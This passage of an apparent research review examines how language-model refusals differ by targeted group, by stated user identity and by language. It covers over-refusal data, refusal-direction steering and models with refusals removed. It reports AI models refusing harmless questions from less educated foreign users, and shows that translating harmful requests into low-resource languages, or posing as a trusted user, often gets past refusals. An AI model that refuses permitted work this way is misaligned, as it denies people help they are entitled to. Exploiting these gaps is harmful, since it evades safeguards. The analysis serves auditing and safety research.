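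The possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model withstands 60 percent of the attacks built on vicious statements and 20 percent of those built on mild ones, regardless of the target. If 70 percent of the statements about one group are vicious, but only 30 percent of those about another, the two defense rates will be:

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 percent

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 percent

The result would be a gap of 16 points even though the model treated the groups alike. Still, severity is unlikely to explain everything. For it to account for the difference between 31 and 7 percent in Qwen3-32B, the statements about Black people would have to be vicious more than four times as often as those about people with mental disabilities, even if the model never withstood an attack built on a mild statement. If it sometimes did, the imbalance would have to be even greater.

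The Portuguese results offer a partial check, because they come from a different collection of statements. These are the average deviations for the groups that appear in both languages, in percentage points:

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
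| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Disabled people | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The English and Portuguese rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Black people are at the top and disabled people at the bottom in both. This similarity would be surprising if the English ranking only reflected which statements ToxiGen happened to contain.

Both collections could still share a bias. Hostility toward disabled people may often take the form of pity or complaints about special treatment, which sound milder than racial hatred in any language. One of the Portuguese statements accuses disabled people of posing as victims instead of trying to fit in, and a model might mistake that for an opinion about social policy. A test would have to make the same accusation against every group to separate the effect of the target group from the effect of the insult.

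The deviations are also about half as large in Portuguese, averaging 2.9 points in either direction compared with 5.5 in English. Brito and colleagues suggest that models learned their uneven protections mainly from English text and apply them less strongly in other languages. The differences between the two test sets, noted earlier, could also have made the Portuguese deviations smaller, so the comparison is better evidence of how the groups rank than of how large the gaps are.

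### Whether larger models protect groups less evenly

Brito and colleagues also argue that inequality increases with model size. Their main example is Qwen 3. Its average defense rate rose from 2 percent in the version with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 16 percent in the version with 32 billion. The standard deviation across groups, which measures how far the groups typically lie from the average, rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

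An obvious objection is that the small model was too close to zero to show much inequality. A group can't have a negative defense rate, so when the average is 2 percent no group can be more than 2 points below it. One way to allow for this is to divide the spread by the average:

0.004 / 0.02 = 0.20

0.062 / 0.16 ≈ 0.39

Relative to its average, the larger model was still about twice as uneven as the smaller one. It was also more uneven when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successful to failed defenses, with the spread rising from roughly 0.20 to 0.46.

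An average near zero does not completely rule out a large spread between groups. If the small model had withstood 26 percent of the attacks on one group and none of those on the other twelve, its average would still have been 2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.069. Its actual results were even because it withstood almost none of the attacks on any group.

Random variation works in favor of the claim. With 2,000 prompts per group and a true defense rate of 2 percent for everyone, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of:

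√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2000) ≈ 0.003

This noise accounts for most of the 0.004 that the researchers observed. Subtracting the square of the noise from the square of the observed variation, then taking the square root, leaves about 0.0025 of real variation, or an eighth of the average. The published figures have so few digits, however, that the real variation could be almost zero. For the larger model, the same calculation gives noise of about 0.008, which is too small to matter beside 0.062. Because noise makes the small model look more uneven than it was, the true increase in unevenness from the small model to the larger one is probably somewhat greater than the ratios suggest.

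The gap between groups did widen in the larger Qwen model, but disabled people were not worse off. Brito and colleagues write that protection for people with disabilities stagnated at 7 and 8 percent. However, given the small model's average and spread, no group in it could have had a defense rate above about 4 percent. Both disability groups must therefore have gained at least a few points in the larger model, though Black people gained far more.

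It is also doubtful that size itself is the cause. The Gemma 3 family did follow the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.025 at 1 billion parameters and nearly 0.095 at 27 billion. But Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, withstood 36 percent of attacks with a standard deviation of about 0.059, for a ratio of 0.16. It did better than Qwen3-32B on both counts. Its training apparently mattered more than its size. The same model later improved on a group that Brito and colleagues had left out of further training. The comparison within the Llama family also doesn't isolate size, because the researchers used version 3.2 for the two small models, 3.1 for the medium one and 3.3 for the large one. The developer may have changed the safety training between versions.

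The trend can't continue indefinitely, because an average near 100 percent leaves as little room for differences between groups as an average near zero. A model that withstood 99 percent of these attacks could have only a few points between most of its groups. In the best-documented comparison, Qwen moved from almost no protection to a little. Developers who add protection to a weak model should expect it to protect some groups more than others, but the results don't show that the strongest models are the least equal.

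### Rare failures and the mix of prompts

Al Hasan and Biswas also used ToxiGen, but they gave its prompts to the models directly instead of disguising them as requests. The models they tested date from between 2023 and early 2025. ToxiGen contains about 251,000 prompts about 13 groups, half of them toxic. Most of the models complied harmfully so seldom that the gaps between groups are fractions of a percentage point:

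| Model | Group with the lowest harmful compliance | Group with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | Asian people, 2.58% | People with mental disabilities, 8.99% |
| Jais-7B | Muslims, 1.37% | Women, 3.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | People with mental disabilities, 0.05% | Jews, 0.59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Muslims, 0.04% | Women, 0.20% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Twelve groups, 0.00% | Chinese people, 0.02% |

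Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models consistently fail to block attacks on disabled people, but their figures do not support this in general. They do support it for Airavata, whose rate for mental disability is the highest for any group in the study. Apart from a tie in Qwen-2-7B, no other model had its worst result for mental disability, and none had it for physical disability. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, mental disability was the best-protected category.

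If about half the prompts about each group are toxic, as in the whole collection, Llama-3.1-8B's small percentages correspond to harmful compliance with around 19 prompts about women and four about Muslims, out of more than 9,000 each. That gap of 15 responses may be real, but it is small, and a second judge model put Llama's overall rate of harmful compliance about ten times higher than the first did. Airavata's gap of more than 6 percentage points corresponds to several hundred responses and is much harder to dismiss.

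Over-refusal varied far more. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 11.52 percent of those about Latinos and an even higher share of those about Jews.

Overall refusal rates can also mislead when the groups have different shares of toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for the mix by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same toxic share as the benchmark as a whole. Suppose that a model refuses 80 percent of toxic prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones, whichever group they concern:

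| Target group | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Raw refusal rate | Adjusted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 400 | 52% | 45% |
| Group B | 400 | 600 | 38% | 45% |

The raw rate for group A is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52 percent. Half of all prompts in this benchmark are toxic, so the adjusted rate for either group is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 percent. The adjustment removes the raw gap of 14 points, which came entirely from the choice of prompts.

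Al Hasan and Biswas report the raw rate minus the adjusted rate, which is +7 points for group A and −7 for group B. A little algebra shows that this number always equals:

(toxic share for the group − toxic share for the benchmark) × (refusal rate for toxic prompts − refusal rate for harmless prompts)

For group A, that is (0.6 − 0.5) × (80 − 10) = 7. The number measures how far a group's mix of prompts distorts its raw refusal rate. It is zero for any group with an average mix, however differently the model treats that group, so it can't reveal unequal treatment. Al Hasan and Biswas nevertheless label positive values as overprotection and negative ones as underprotection. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the value for people with physical disabilities is +1.16 points. This means that their raw refusal rate was about a point too high because their share of toxic prompts was above average, not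 that the model overprotected them.

The adjusted rate is a fairer basis for comparison, but it still combines protection with over-refusal. If the model refused 70 percent of toxic prompts and 20 percent of harmless ones about some third group, the adjusted rate would again be 45 percent. But the model would let through 50 percent more toxic prompts than it did for groups A and B, and refuse twice as many harmless ones. Auditors are better off comparing groups on toxic and harmless prompts separately, which makes the adjustment unnecessary.

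The same kind of correction could help with MiJaBench. Researchers could rate the severity of its hateful statements, compare groups at equal severity, and see how much of the disability gap remains.

### Which groups have the weakest protection

The studies give quite different answers, as the table shows. The joke experiment by Kim and colleagues belongs in the comparison because it used the same 80 templates for every identity:

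| Study | Models and release years | Same wording for every group? | Stronger protection | Weaker protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khorramrouz and Levy | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Yes | Transgender people, Jews, Muslims, Mexicans | Men, women, Taoists, Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Brito and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024–2025) | No | Black and LGBTQIA+ people | Disabled and Chinese people |
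| Al Hasan and Biswas | Openly available models (2023–2025) | No | Varies by model | Varies by model |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner (2024–2025) | Yes | Disabled, poor, Black and female targets | Able-bodied, wealthy, White and male targets |

The results differ most for disability. Four of the five models in the joke experiment refused jokes by an able-bodied person about a physically disabled one 47.5 to 63.8 points more often than the reverse. In MiJaBench, disabled people are the least protected of the groups common to both languages. But MiJaBench covers only groups that face discrimination and has no prompts about able-bodied, White or male targets. Models could protect disabled people much better than able-bodied people and still protect them worse than Black people. The results for Chinese people can be reconciled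 in the same way. GPT-4o refused requests about them more often than requests about most other nationalities, but MiJaBench compares them mainly with racial and religious minorities that models protect more strongly.

The kind of prompt also matters. Two of the studies tested Llama-3.3-70B with English prompts derived from ToxiGen. When Brito and colleagues disguised the hateful statements as requests, the model protected Black people far better than people with physical disabilities. When Al Hasan and Biswas submitted ToxiGen's prompts directly, its harmful compliance rates for the two groups were 0.03 and 0.06 percent. Plain prompts can be so easy for a model to handle that they hide a weakness that harder prompts reveal.

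Some of the differences may come from the models. In Grok 4, released in July 2025, nearly all the gaps in the joke experiment were 10 points or smaller, except for a 25-point gap between jokes about Black people and jokes about White people. An auditor who assumed that Grok behaved like Claude or GPT-4o would have been wrong about most groups.

Brito and colleagues suspect that models have memorized protections for the groups most prominent in American public debate. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that developers' safety data concentrates on a few well-known categories. Neither team examined the training data, so these explanations are still guesses, though plausible ones for disability.

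It works less well for women, even though they are a well-known group. Khorramrouz and Levy found that Llama and Gemini protected women and men less than transgender people. Women were below average in the English part of MiJaBench, and they had the highest harmful compliance rate in four of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, including Llama-3.3-70B. The joke experiment suggests that models protect women better than men. Together, these results place women somewhere between men and the other groups that face discrimination.

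The most recent evidence points the same way, though it concerns recognizing hate speech, not refusals. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four models whether statements were hateful. They used 421 templates with identical wording for seven groups, and compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six on the same templates. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The difference was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful statements about women. None of the models had particular trouble with statements about disabled people.

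The models also had to explain their decisions. When Hy4 missed a statement about women, it often described the statement as personal dislike of an individual, yet it called the same words an attack on a protected group when they referred to someone else. This happened in 22 of the 30 templates that it missed. A model's explanation need not reflect how it reached its answer, and a phrase like "women like you" can be a personal insult. But the models did not interpret statements about other groups as leniently. Companies use language models as safety filters, and a filter with this bias would let more abuse of women through.

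Wang and Song's restriction of the comparison to templates with identical wording also changed another finding. Before it, the models appeared to flag harmless statements about some groups much more often than others. Most of that difference came from slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, which the test includes for only some groups. Any benchmark that gives each group different material could have the same problem.

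Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech to the instructions that explicitly listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not close. The definition did not mention immigrants, and with it in place, one of the models missed more of the hateful statements about them.

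## Refusals that depend on who is asking

Researchers can also keep the request and its target fixed and change who appears to be asking. Some of the gaps are large. For example, one model left harmless exam questions unanswered three times as often when the user seemed to be a foreigner with little schooling. But the largest gaps come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and often from tests that use biographies few real users would write. Age is a special case because companies now deliberately treat minors differently.

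### Describing the user and assigning a role

Researchers usually test for these refusals by putting a short biography before the request, as if the user were introducing herself. In other experiments, they tell the model to adopt a persona, such as a nurse from Ohio. The persona describes the model's role, not the requester, and a model may decline a role for reasons unrelated to whom it is willing to help.

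*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had several models answer a survey about abortion in the role of 627 women. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused, for 8 to 10 percent of the women in each of three runs. Some of its refusals cited the involvement of a minor. These refusals are weak evidence of how the model treats young users, because a model that won't invent a girl's opinions about abortion might still answer a girl's question about it.

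Models can also refuse inconsistently when asked to adopt a persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that refusal rates differed between personas of different races in six of seven models, and that personas with similar meanings could have different rates. They consider some gaps defensible, since a model asked to imitate certain political figures may be more likely to produce harmful text.

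### Stated biographies in GPT-3.5

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) ran an early test of how users' self-descriptions affect refusals. They had GPT-3.5 write five biographies for each identity, then sent it each biography followed by a sensitive request, for a total of more than 225,000 requests. They kept only requests that the model had refused for some but not all of 22 trial users. This makes differences easier to detect, but it probably also makes the gaps larger than they would be for ordinary requests.

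Political identity had the clearest effect. The model refused much more often when the user asked for an argument that he or she would probably disagree with:

| Position requested | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% refused | 76% refused |
| Liberal | 68% refused | 40% refused |

Li and colleagues present the demographic results as charts and significance tests, but the sums of squares in their appendix allow an estimate of the gaps. For two groups with n scores each, the difference between their averages is √(2 × SS / n), where SS is the sum of squares for the comparison. For conservative requests, each political group has 150 scores (five biographies times 30 requests), and the sum of squares is 774.4:

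√(2 × 774.4 / 150) ≈ 3.2

If each score counts refusals in ten attempts, the gap is 32 percentage points, which matches the table. The same calculation gives these gaps for the 45 requests for illegal or otherwise prohibited information:

| More often refused | Less often refused | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asian-American users | Hispanic users | 13.7 points |
| Asian-American users | White users | 11.8 points |
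| Users aged 35–44 | Users aged 55–64 | 8.2 points |
| Users aged 13–17 | Users aged 55–64 | 6.3 points |
| Women | Men | 3.4 points |

Li and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 refused minors more often than adults, which is true when the two adult groups are combined. However, the model refused teenagers about 2 points less often than users aged 35 to 44, though this difference was not statistically significant. Any extra protection for minors in these results is therefore only relative to the oldest users.

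The evidence for demographic gaps is also weaker than the evidence for political ones. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same race, refusals of prohibited information differed significantly between the sets, but refusals of political requests did not. A gap of 3 points between women and men could easily come from the choice of which five women and five men to describe. The biographies also differed in content between groups, since those of Asian-American users always named the country their family came from, while some of those of White users gave no ancestry.

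GPT-3.5 refused requests for prohibited information 5 percent more often from Los Angeles Chargers fans than from Philadelphia Eagles fans. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more the model's refusals for that team's fans tended to resemble its refusals for conservative users (r = 0.42). The model may therefore have been inferring users' politics from other details.

These gaps matter to potential victims as well as to users. If a model more readily gives dangerous information to someone who sounds 60, then someone planning abuse can claim to be 60 to get it. Li and colleagues warn that people could exploit such biases by posing as a more trusted kind of user.

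### How much the persona matters in newer models

OpenAI has released many successors to GPT-3.5, and some model families now refuse harmless tasks much less often. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 openly available models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. With nine wordings of the instructions, each model received about 127,000 prompts.

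Refusal rates averaged 1.4 percent for the logic task, 5.6 percent for politeness and 14.7 percent for offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87.4 percent of the prompts, Llama3-8B 23.5 percent and Llama3.2-3B only 0.1 percent. Qwen2.5-32B never refused. While refusals fell in newer Llama models, they rose in Google's Gemma family, from 0.2 percent for Gemma-7B to 13.2 percent for Gemma2-9B. Nearly all of Gemma2-9B's refusals disappeared when the prompt named no persona.

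Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank the choice of model as the strongest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. In their published averages, the overall refusal rate was 7.2 percent, with the three tasks weighted equally. The rates for individual models differed from this overall rate by about 9 percentage points on average, those for tasks by 5, and those for personas by a little over 2.

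The low ranking of prompt wording is debatable. In the researchers' own regression, telling the model to answer only with the label cut the odds of refusal by a factor of four to seven compared with the baseline wording. Only the Black and White personas had larger effects, measured against an atheist persona.

Across the 16 models, the average refusal rate was highest for Black personas (14.7 percent) and White personas (12.3 percent), and lowest for able-bodied people (4.2 percent) and men (4.3 percent). These averages mostly reflect old models, because two versions of Llama 2 produced 72 percent of all refusals. Perhaps any mention of race was enough to make some models refuse, since caution about groups that face discrimination would not alone explain why White personas ranked second.

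The prompts were questions about how "a Black person" or "a White person" would label a text, and they didn't describe the user or give the model a role. A model could refuse because answering requires generalizing about a race, which is arguably a sensible reason. The automatic count also treated any response that began with "No" as a refusal, even though several prompts were yes-or-no questions.

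This study is good evidence that experimenters can mistake a quirk of one model or task for a general bias. It is weaker evidence that newer models treat users equally, because a model that never refuses harmless classification tasks might still refuse harmful requests from some groups more often than from others.

### Education, English and nationality

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used biographies that do describe the user. They put them before 1,817 harmless multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions, and counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the answers. These are the refusal rates:

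| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |

Only Claude's refusal rate rose substantially, and only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Neither trait had much effect alone. If their effects had added up, Claude would have refused these users about 3.5 percent of the time (3.01 + 3.77 − 3.32). A test that varied education only among Americans and nationality only among PhD students would have missed this increase.

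Some of the refusals look like misplaced safety measures. Claude declined to tell a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, and it declined to answer a question about when ovulation usually occurs. It answered both questions correctly when the prompt included no biography.

Other refusals were stranger. When asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It had apparently mistaken the user's biography for a role and feigned the ignorance it attributed to that character. The 10.9 percent figure therefore includes both safety refusals and apparent role-play, though the user gets no answer in either case. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of the responses they examined for less educated users.

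The less educated Russian in the study, Alexei, writes in broken English, lives in a small village and spends his days fishing, so he differs from the more educated Russian in much more than schooling. A follow-up experiment isolated the effect of education better by giving each pair of users the same hobbies and very similar language. On the science questions, Claude's score fell from 94.8 to 69.3 percent when an Iranian user had less education, but only from 94.1 to 91.7 percent for an American. These scores count both refusals and wrong answers as failures. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment.

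### Gender identity and GPT-4V

In *Refusal as Silence* (2026), Luo, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that analyzes images. They asked it to classify the person in each of 630 images as female or male, once with no persona and once with each of 20 personas that combined a race and a gender identity, for a total of 13,230 requests. An earlier version of the paper, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

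GPT-4V refused 32 percent (Native American) to 56 percent (White) of the images when the prompt described a transgender person, and 18 percent (Native American) to 40 percent (Black) when it described a non-binary person. The rates for men and women of the same races were substantially lower. Race had no consistent effect, since the White persona had the highest rate among transgender people but the third highest among non-binary people.

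The gap vanished when the researchers asked what emotion the same faces showed. GPT-4V was evidently reacting to the combination of a transgender or non-binary identity and a request to sort people into two genders, not refusing transgender users in general.

The prompts' wording may have contributed. Each prompt stated an identity in the first person, then gave the words "my response is" and the two options. GPT-4V therefore had to complete the user's own answer, which mixes self-description with role-play. It might have refused to attribute a two-gender judgment to a non-binary person but answered a direct question about the picture from the same person.

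Many of the refusals also disappeared when the images were resubmitted. Luo and colleagues resubmitted refused images until the refusal rate stopped falling, and the rate for the Asian transgender persona dropped from 46 to 28 percent. Users matching that persona could often get an answer eventually, but they would need more attempts than others.

### How closely the biographies resemble real use

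Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Few people write a paragraph about their village before asking a science question. Alexei's prompts are also inconsistent, because his broken English is followed by a question in flawless textbook prose.

Stating an identity may even shift refusals in the opposite direction from writing in a dialect, as in the experiment by Haq and Saldías. An auditor who used only biographies could therefore predict the opposite of what many Black users experience.

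Chatbots increasingly receive information about their users. ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation to the next, so the model can have a user's biography without the user repeating it. A realistic test would scatter such details through earlier conversations, the way people reveal them.

Using records of real conversations would avoid the need to invent users, but different groups ask about different things. A raw comparison of refusal rates for teenagers and pensioners, for example, would mix the effect of who is asking with the effect of what they ask. Researchers could separate the two by replaying the same real requests with different user histories.

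### When age should change the answer

Treating users differently is easiest to justify when a trait changes how much harm the response could do. Sexual or violent role-play, for example, carries different risks for a 14-year-old than for an adult. *SaplingGuard* (2026) argues for considering age because content acceptable for most adults may carry other risks for a child. A user's nationality, by contrast, doesn't affect whether it is safe to explain ovulation.

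OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult, and that it would default to the under-18 version when unsure of a user's age. The company began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates age from signals such as conversation topics, the times of day when someone uses the account and how long the account has existed. Users it estimates to be under 18 may see less content that shows graphic violence or promotes unhealthy dieting, and they face limits on sexual, romantic or violent role-play.

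A drawback of age detection is over-refusal for adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this has happened to some users. They can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document, which some see as an invasion of privacy.

Even a fairly accurate system would mistake many adults for minors, because most users are adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 90 percent of the minors but only 5 percent of the adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults. An auditor would also want to know who those 45 adults are, because if the system mistook adults who write simple English for teenagers, the age rule would disproportionately restrict immigrants.

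A model can give unsuitable responses even when it is told the user's age. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-4B on requests for recommendations, telling it that the user was a teenager. The model gave unsuitable responses more often when the request lacked a warning word such as "explicit" or "vulgar". The pattern persisted when the user was described as a child, a high school sophomore, or an exact age from 13 to 16. The model seemed to rely more on suspicious words in the request than on the user's age.

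Stating the user's age helps to some extent. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) compares responses to the same kinds of questions with no sign of a child, with an implied child, and with an instruction that the user is aged 7 to 11. Average scores for child safety rose by 0.89 points with the implied child and by 1.67 with the stated age. However, 83.8 percent of the responses about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. A child who asks about self-harm may need help urgently, so a higher refusal rate on these questions could mean worse protection.

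*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting such responses. The system turns both unsafe answers and bare refusals into guidance suited to a teenager, and it mostly leaves acceptable answers alone. In the paper's tests, it substantially reduced both unsafe responses and refusals.

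## Refusals in different languages

The language of a request can affect refusals far more than a user's biography does. In a 2026 experiment, a model failed to refuse 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English and 92.0 percent of the same requests in Tajik. Gaps this wide appear mainly in small, openly available models and in languages with little training text. They also overstate the danger, because misunderstandings and gibberish count as failures to refuse even though they don't help anyone do harm.

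### From the first findings to 2026

*All Languages Matter* (2023) reported that four widely used models were less safe in other languages than in English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, list ChatGPT's safety scores from that period as 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali. Safety training in the weaker languages worked poorly at first. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that training on examples in a high-resource language, meaning one with plenty of text for training models, made harmful responses rarer, but training in a low-resource language made little or no difference.

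Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that English still dominated safety research and that few developers reported any multilingual safety work. They recommend publishing the result for the worst language as well as the average. A model that scores 99 in nine languages and 63 in a tenth still averages above 95.

Developers' own tests still tend to cover only a handful of languages, such as the seven in Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and the six in xAI's on Grok 4. Outside researchers have tested more languages, but mostly on older and smaller models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages with Google Translate. They then translated the responses back into English for a judge model to label. These are some of the shares that three models did not refuse:

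| Model | English | German | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba, a Nigerian language, was by far the worst protected. The amount of available text can't be the only cause of these gaps, since all three models did worse in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, which has less text available.

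Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, using a single model, Qwen2.5-14B. The resource class in the table runs from 0 (least text and tools) to 5:

| Language | Native speakers | Resource class | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7% |
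| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0% |

Protection followed a language's resource class rather than its number of speakers. Belarusian was better protected than Yoruba despite having about a ninth as many speakers, though its close resemblance to Russian may have helped the model.

Ivanova's compliance rates count every response that is not a refusal, including harmless ones. In Belarusian, only about 16 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer, so roughly a third of the non-refusals were harmless. That share could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, because the model probably writes those languages less well.

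### A partly shared signal

A patch made in English is more likely to work in other languages if the model has one mechanism for refusing rather than a separate one for each language. Models represent text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that tracks its tendency to refuse.

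Wang and colleagues calculated this direction separately for each language and found that the directions were roughly parallel. Strengthening the English direction made the models refuse more in other languages. In most languages, they then refused nearly all harmful requests, and Gemma's failures to refuse in Yoruba fell by about half. The models therefore seem to use largely the same mechanism to refuse in different languages.

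The weak point may be recognizing when to use it. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly the models separated harmful from harmless requests with the silhouette score. For a given request, it is:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to requests of the same kind, and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two kinds are clearly separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Llama averaged 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai.

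This explanation is incomplete. Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, better than in German, yet it failed to refuse 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 3.5 percent in German. Ivanova's results fit the explanation better, with scores of 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.09 in the three languages with the weakest protection.

Ivanova also found that the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while those for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik diverged from it. When she strengthened the English signal, failures to refuse fell to 1 percent in Belarusian but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. Bashkir and Tajik showed a related signal at other stages of the model's processing, so the model may detect the harm without this triggering a refusal.

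For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the English signal appeared in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If e is the English direction and t is the direction in the other language, the share is:

100 × (e · t) / (e · e)

A value of 100 would mean that the full English signal is present, and a negative value would mean that harmful requests push the model in the opposite direction. Across three models and four languages, 11 of the 12 combinations had values between −8 and 9. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27.

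Native speakers wrote two versions of each request, a corrected literal translation and one adapted to local culture. The adaptation made little difference. For Swahili in Llama, the shares were 27.3 and 27.7 percent. The estimated probability of a standard refusal averaged 1.05 percent for literal requests and 1.15 percent for localized ones. These estimates cover only a list of stock phrases, so actual refusal rates could be much higher. Still, there is no sign that local content caused the weakness, because it was already present with the literal translations.

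### Safety gain and safety cost

If a model is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in a particular language, it can fulfill more of the harmful ones and refuse more of the harmless ones. Speakers of that language then get less protection and less help.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for this pattern in four models and six languages. They compared each model with a copy whose refusals someone had largely removed, and defined two measures:

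- Safety gain is the copy's rate of unsafe responses minus the original model's rate.
- Safety cost is how often a judge model finds the copy's answer more helpful than the original's, on harmless requests that merely look sensitive.

At a cost of 50 percent, the judge favors neither model. The table gives the cost in English and the average difference for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai:

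| Model | Safety cost in English | Difference in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | −10.3 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently has a higher "cost" for speakers of languages other than English, but only two of the four models show this clearly. "Cost" is also misleading for those two. Gemma's average outside English was about 37 percent, so the judge still usually preferred the original model to the copy, though by a smaller margin than in English.

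The copies with refusals removed are imperfect substitutes for models that never had safety training, because removing refusals can damage other abilities. If it damaged English more than Arabic, the loss attributed to safety training would look larger in Arabic. Yoon and colleagues checked this with ordinary requests that should not trigger caution. On these requests, the extra loss outside English vanished for Qwen2.5 and fell to 6.2 points for Gemma, which suggests that most of the difference comes from how the models handle sensitive topics.

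They also trained a small Qwen3 model with and without safety examples, which avoids using the altered copies. The negative effect was again smaller outside English. This supports the method, but the results for the Qwen3 family contradict the main conclusion, so the experiment provides little evidence about Gemma or Qwen2.5.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was fairly reliable. When it and a native speaker both chose a winner, they agreed in 88 to 93 percent of cases. However, the check used only one speaker per language, and nobody checked the judgments in Arabic, Vietnamese or Thai. Restricting the comparison to answers of similar length also reduced the extra penalty by about 30 percent.

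Yoon and colleagues say that most of the other languages have a "double penalty" of lower gain and higher cost. But a lower gain need not mean weaker protection. Qwen2.5's gain was 56.8 points in Thai and 59.4 in English, yet the model gave unsafe responses to only 3.2 percent of harmful requests in Thai, compared with 6.7 percent in English. The gain was lower because the copy also gave fewer unsafe responses in Thai. Many of the differences in gain are also tiny. Gemma's gain was 2.2 points lower in Arabic than in English, which is about seven requests if there were 315 per language, as the published percentages imply.

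Llama in Arabic is a better example of a double penalty. It gave unsafe responses to 15.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 7.9 percent in English, and its safety cost was 4.6 points higher. The unsafe response rate was 8.9 percent in Thai, the only one of the five languages that Llama's developer officially supports.

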